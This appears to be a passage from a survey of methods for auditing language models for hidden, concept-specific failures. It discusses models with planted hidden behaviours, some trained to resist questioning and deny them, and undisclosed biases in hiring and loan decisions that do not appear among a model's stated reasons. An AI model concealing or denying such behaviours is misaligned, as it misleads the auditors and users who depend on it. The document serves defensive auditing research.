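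An auditor who misses a planted behaviour may not be at fault if the behaviour hardly appears even in the right context. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues used a lower standard and found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more often than the original model did.

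Planting a defect can damage a model's other abilities, and it is hard to say in advance whether that damage makes a blind test too easy or too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. The agent learned more about the racial bias from models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a bias concerning women from models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

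Defenders of planted defects reply that some of these models are not meant to be typical. *Three types of model organism* classes AuditBench as a set of worst cases, which should be harder to deal with than any real model, so a method that works on them can be trusted elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for models that resist questioning, since a model with an accidental defect has not been trained to deny it. The argument fails where leaks and clear traces make the planted defect easier to find than a natural one.

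It is better to vary how the models are made, as both Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and to trust a method only if it works across the variants. Accidental defects usually come from examples of behaviour, not from documents describing it, so their closest match in AuditBench is probably the less resistant group trained on conversations. In that group, plain conversation succeeded in 33.5% of audits, the internal tools averaged 34.4%, and the batch tools brought only modest gains.

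## Choosing which concepts to probe and confirming a finding

Every method for finding narrow failures searches some candidate class, and a simple argument suggests that this limits all of them:

1. A search has to fix a candidate class, either as a list or through its design.
2. The class comes from somewhere, such as listed attributes, an embedding, a model's internal features, the model's own associations or a second model.
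3. Each of these sources leaves out some concepts.
4. Therefore no audit can show that a model is free of concept-specific failures outside its class.

### Does every search have a class?

An AI auditor that converses freely with a model, without a list of subjects, still raises only those that its training, its instructions and the model's replies lead it to. The class of subjects it can raise is therefore limited, even though nobody can write it down.

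A class of infinitely many groups can also have gaps. Cherian and Candès allow such a class in theory, but the auditor still chooses which groups it contains. For example, a class of every possible age range would be infinite but contain nothing about hospice care. Tang and colleagues require a finite class.

A random sample of real conversations is different because it contains whatever users bring up. Such a sample is the main challenge to the argument's conclusion.

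### What the sources leave out

Developers mostly slice their data by properties that are easy to compute. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results. Developers sliced by text length 61 times, but only three times by a topic that software had to infer from the text. Almost all the other slices used existing labels or simple programs.

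The other sources can miss hospice care: it may fall inside a broader cluster of embeddings, an autoencoder may have no feature for it, the model's output may never mention it, and a second model may have the same defect.

Drawing concepts from several sources should leave smaller gaps than relying on one. If five sources each missed 30% of concepts independently, only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, would be missed by all five. The real share is probably higher, because embeddings, autoencoders and prompt-writing models all learn from similar text and are likely to miss some of the same concepts.

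Overlap between automated code reviews can greatly reduce the benefit of repeating them. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one reading by an AI auditor caught 10.7% of defective programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised the figure to 48.2%, but 36.0% of the correct programs were also flagged by at least one reading.

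In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The second model may have been a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model. Both studies concern mistakes in a given text, not choosing which concepts to probe, but they suggest that combining sources adds false alarms and helps less than it would if the sources were independent.

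### Bounding failures that nobody has named

Evaluators can sample real conversations to estimate how often users will encounter a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 10,000 conversations contain 12 kinds of failure that each appear once, the estimate is 0.12%. This estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, it fell below the true value 43% of the time.

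Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound with a stated confidence level, which stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops when it looks good. Imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u. After each session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

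1 + λ(u − x)

where x is 1 if the session contains a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or higher, the gambler cannot expect a profit, so luck would turn $1 into $20 at most 5% of the time. Once the gambler has $20, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

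This weakens the conclusion that an audit can show nothing outside its class, but a useful bound on rare failures takes many conversations. The hospice defect affects 0.1% × 52%, or 0.052%, of conversations. Even with the largest bets, the gambler would need about 5,800 conversations in a row without a new kind of failure to get the bound below that rate. Li and colleagues tried the method on real sessions with coding agents and needed 3,045 sessions on average to get the bound below 10%, which is almost 200 times the hospice defect's rate.

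The bound also depends on what counts as new. If the evaluator has already seen evasive answers on other subjects and groups the hospice answers with them, the defect does not raise the bound. The method also does not account for how much harm a failure does, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A sample of real use can therefore put an upper bound on how often unfamiliar failures occur, but it cannot show that there is no subject on which the model usually fails.

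### Ranking the candidates

An evaluator who cannot test every concept can rank them by expected harm, which is the chance of a defect times the number of people affected times the harm to each. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations a day about hospice care and 50,000 about recipes. The evaluator puts the chance of a defect at 1% for hospice care and 0.1% for recipes, and rates the harm of a bad answer at 20 and 1, respectively. Hospice care scores 0.01 × 1,000 × 20 = 200, and recipes score 0.001 × 50,000 × 1 = 50. These inputs are rough guesses, so only large differences in the scores mean much.

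Four kinds of evidence help with the chance of a defect:

- **Training data.** Subjects and dialects that are scarce in the data, or that filters remove, deserve a higher rank. So do sensitive subjects that resemble the fine-tuning examples in structure, because of context confusion.
- **The developer's interests.** A company has reasons to influence what its model says about its products, owners, competitors and regulators.
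- **Legal pressure.** Chinese law explains why testers looked at Taiwan and Falun Gong, and laws against insulting a king or president suggest other places to look.
- **Incident reports.** A failure in one company's model is a reason to test the same subject in others.

All four favour subjects that somebody already has reason to suspect. Incident reports also depend on users noticing a problem, and the family of a dying patient may not realise that an answer about morphine was evasive. Software that suggests ideas can narrow the search too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), generated suggestions helped people who did not know where to start, but six participants said the suggestions limited them to the kinds of attack the software proposed.

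An evaluator should therefore use part of the budget to test concepts chosen at random. If 10,000 concepts drawn at random from a dictionary of 45,000 show no defects, and the tests are reliable, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the whole dictionary contains at most 11 defective concepts. If there were 12, the chance of missing them all would be about (35,000 / 45,000)¹², or 4.9%.

### False alarms among 10,000 concepts

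Testing 10,000 concepts with ten prompts each takes 100,000 prompts. The earlier rule flags a concept if the model fails at least three of its ten prompts. If the model fails 2% of the time on a healthy concept, the rule has a 0.086% chance of flagging that concept by mistake, or about nine false alarms across 10,000 healthy concepts.

This assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches every bad answer but also wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the apparent failure rate on a healthy concept is

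0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

and the chance of three or more apparent failures in ten is

1 − (0.931¹⁰ + 10 × 0.069 × 0.931⁹ + 45 × 0.069² × 0.931⁸) = 0.0273

That makes about 270 false alarms. A judge that correctly judges 95% of good answers has produced 30 times as many false alarms as a perfect one.

A second round removes nearly all of the false alarms. Testing each of the 270 concepts on 20 new prompts adds about 5,400 prompts, or 5% of the original number. If the evaluator requires seven failures out of 20, a healthy concept has a 0.026% chance of being flagged again, so the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.07. The hospice defect would be flagged in both rounds about 95% of the time. The prompts must be new for the same reason that auditors split their data in two.

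A second round of testing with fresh prompts does not correct for a biased judge, because a judge that treats any gentle answer about death as evasive will flag the new hospice prompts too.

### Moving prompts towards suspicious slices

The first round can also use fewer prompts if earlier results determine the next test, an approach Huang and colleagues call adaptive probing. In a simple version, the evaluator starts with three prompts per concept and adds the other seven only if at least one of the three fails. With a perfect judge, about 590 healthy concepts would go on to the full test, for a total of about 34,000 prompts instead of 100,000. The chance of catching the hospice defect falls from 96% to 87%, mostly because the model answers all three initial prompts well 11% of the time. With the judge that wrongly flags 5% of good answers, the total rises to about 44,000 prompts.

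The evaluator can catch some of those misses by testing further after a concept passes its first prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies prompts that produced no failures in a few attempts. It ranks them by early results and information in the prompts, then uses the remaining budget on the highest-ranked ones. An evaluator could similarly give more prompts to a concept that has passed so far but closely resembles one that failed.

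*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method to measure how much better a model performs on one group than on another. The auditor trains two small stand-in models to reproduce the tested model's scores so far. One is trained to make the gap between the groups as large as those scores allow, and the other to make it as small as they allow. The auditor then queries the tested model on the texts where the stand-ins' scores differ most, retrains the stand-ins with the results, and repeats until their two gaps are close.

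On a hate speech classifier with a planted bias, this method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling, which draws a fixed share from each group. The reduction was smaller on GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model without a planted bias, from 1,748 queries to 340. The method needs correct answers and group labels for every text, so it can measure a suspected gap with few queries but does not help choose which group to examine.

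Adaptive sampling distorts the overall failure rate because it over-represents suspicious subjects. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result by its subject's share of real use divided by that subject's share of the test. If hospice care makes up 0.1% of real conversations and 5% of the test prompts, each hospice failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The evaluator has to know both shares and should keep drawing some prompts from ordinary use so that no weight becomes very large.

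### Swapping only the concept

Once a concept has passed the second round, the evaluator should check that the concept causes the failures. The most direct way is to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, as CrowdStrike did when it changed the client but not the coding task. In one pair, a nurse might ask how to explain a morphine dose to a hospice patient's family, and then to the family of someone recovering from surgery. Only pairs with different results count in this test. In 100 pairs, the hospice defect would produce about 51 in which only the hospice version fails and about one in which only the other version fails.

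A swap is a fair test only if the same standard applies to both versions of the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sorts about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic details should affect a correct response. A question about hospice care may properly call for a different recommended dose, but the answer should be just as plain.

Models also change their answers when nothing important has changed. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence. They then repeated an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, using rewording as a baseline. Only five of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller of two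 models.

The rewording has to change about as much text as the swap does. The share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question as the researchers reworded more of the prompt. Their repeat study used only 100 cases and a strict threshold, so it doesn't rule out an effect of gender. They did find a small but clear gender bias on professional biographies.

Random changes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel when an evaluator compares two failure rates. A gap of 50 points, as in the hospice example, is far too large for rewording of this kind to explain, but the evaluator needs the baseline to interpret a gap of three or four points.

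### Finding the boundary

The first name for a concept is often slightly wrong, so the evaluator should also test close neighbours. Suppose that 100 prompts on each of these subjects give the following results:

| Subject | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Hospice care | 52% |
| Caring for a dying relative at home | 49% |
| Pain relief after surgery | 2% |
| Planning a funeral | 2% |
| A hospice's electricity bill | 3% |

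The defect concerns the care of dying people, wherever they are. The word "hospice" does not trigger it, and neither do the topics of pain relief or death in general. A developer who fixed only the answers about hospices might leave the defect in answers to families caring for someone at home.

### Checking the judge by hand

People should grade a random sample of replies from inside and outside the slice, including ones the judge passed, before seeing the judge's verdicts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, human auditors recorded the same type of failure as the automated detector in 264 of 275 flagged turns. The detector may usually have been right, but the auditors may also have accepted its answers without much thought.

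The sample can also correct the measured failure rate. The evaluator takes the judge's rate on all the replies and adds the average difference between the human and automated grades (human minus automated). In the healthy-concepts example, the judge's rate is 6.9%, which is 4.9 points too high according to the human grades, so the corrected rate is 2%. Li and colleagues build a similar correction into their bound. It reduced the number of sessions needing reliable labels from 3,045 to 896, but the test then took 8,943 sessions in all.

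### Hidden biases in three kinds of decision

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, combine many of these steps. They looked for details that change a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons, and tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The procedure for each task was:

1. Cluster the applications into ten groups and show three from each to a language model, which proposes concepts that might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's replies.
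2. Have a language model write two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less. Drop concepts whose versions differ in other ways. In hiring, this and the removal of duplicates reduced 260 concepts to 90.
3. Test each concept on about 200 applications, then on progressively more. Stop early if the evidence is already strong or if the concept has little chance of reaching significance. This saved about a third of the cost.
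4. Count the pairs in which the decision changed, and compare the two directions, with a correction for the number of concepts.
5. Drop any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

The system found gender and race biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and some new ones. QwQ-32B, for instance, accepted job applicants four percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job did not require it. The p-value was about 0.0000006, far below the corrected threshold of roughly 0.0006. Most effects were between two and six points, and gender is a broad concept, so these are not concept-specific failures under the definition used here. The same steps would work for narrower concepts if a judge's verdict replaced the decision to accept or reject.

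An evaluator looking for misbehaviour should keep the biases that the model mentions. The system's last step removes them because the researchers wanted hidden ones. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the system excluded the result because the model usually mentioned the applicant's English.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the step that detects stated reasons against two people's labels for 100 replies and found it 84% accurate. They also secretly instructed a model to follow 40 biases, and the system found 34 and identified the direction of each correctly. But the biases used concepts that the system had already proposed, so this result does not measure how often it would propose the right concept. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot test a concept that nobody proposes. In five runs on the same model and loan applications, the system found a gender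 bias every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice.

The researchers also tested whether the effect was specific to Spanish, using 200 pairs of résumés per language. If it came simply from knowing a second language, French, German and Mandarin should have had similar effects. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in the four models tested, French by at most 2.0 and German by at most 1.0. Mandarin's effect ranged from zero to 5.5 points. The researchers suggest that the models may be responding partly to ethnicity or culture.

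This is the right kind of test, but the evidence is weak. None of the effects survived correction for multiple comparisons, and in Gemma 3 12B the gap between Spanish and French was only about 1.4 standard errors. The four models did not include QwQ-32B, where the system had found the hidden preference for Spanish. Running the four languages on QwQ-32B with all 1,336 résumés would be a much better test.
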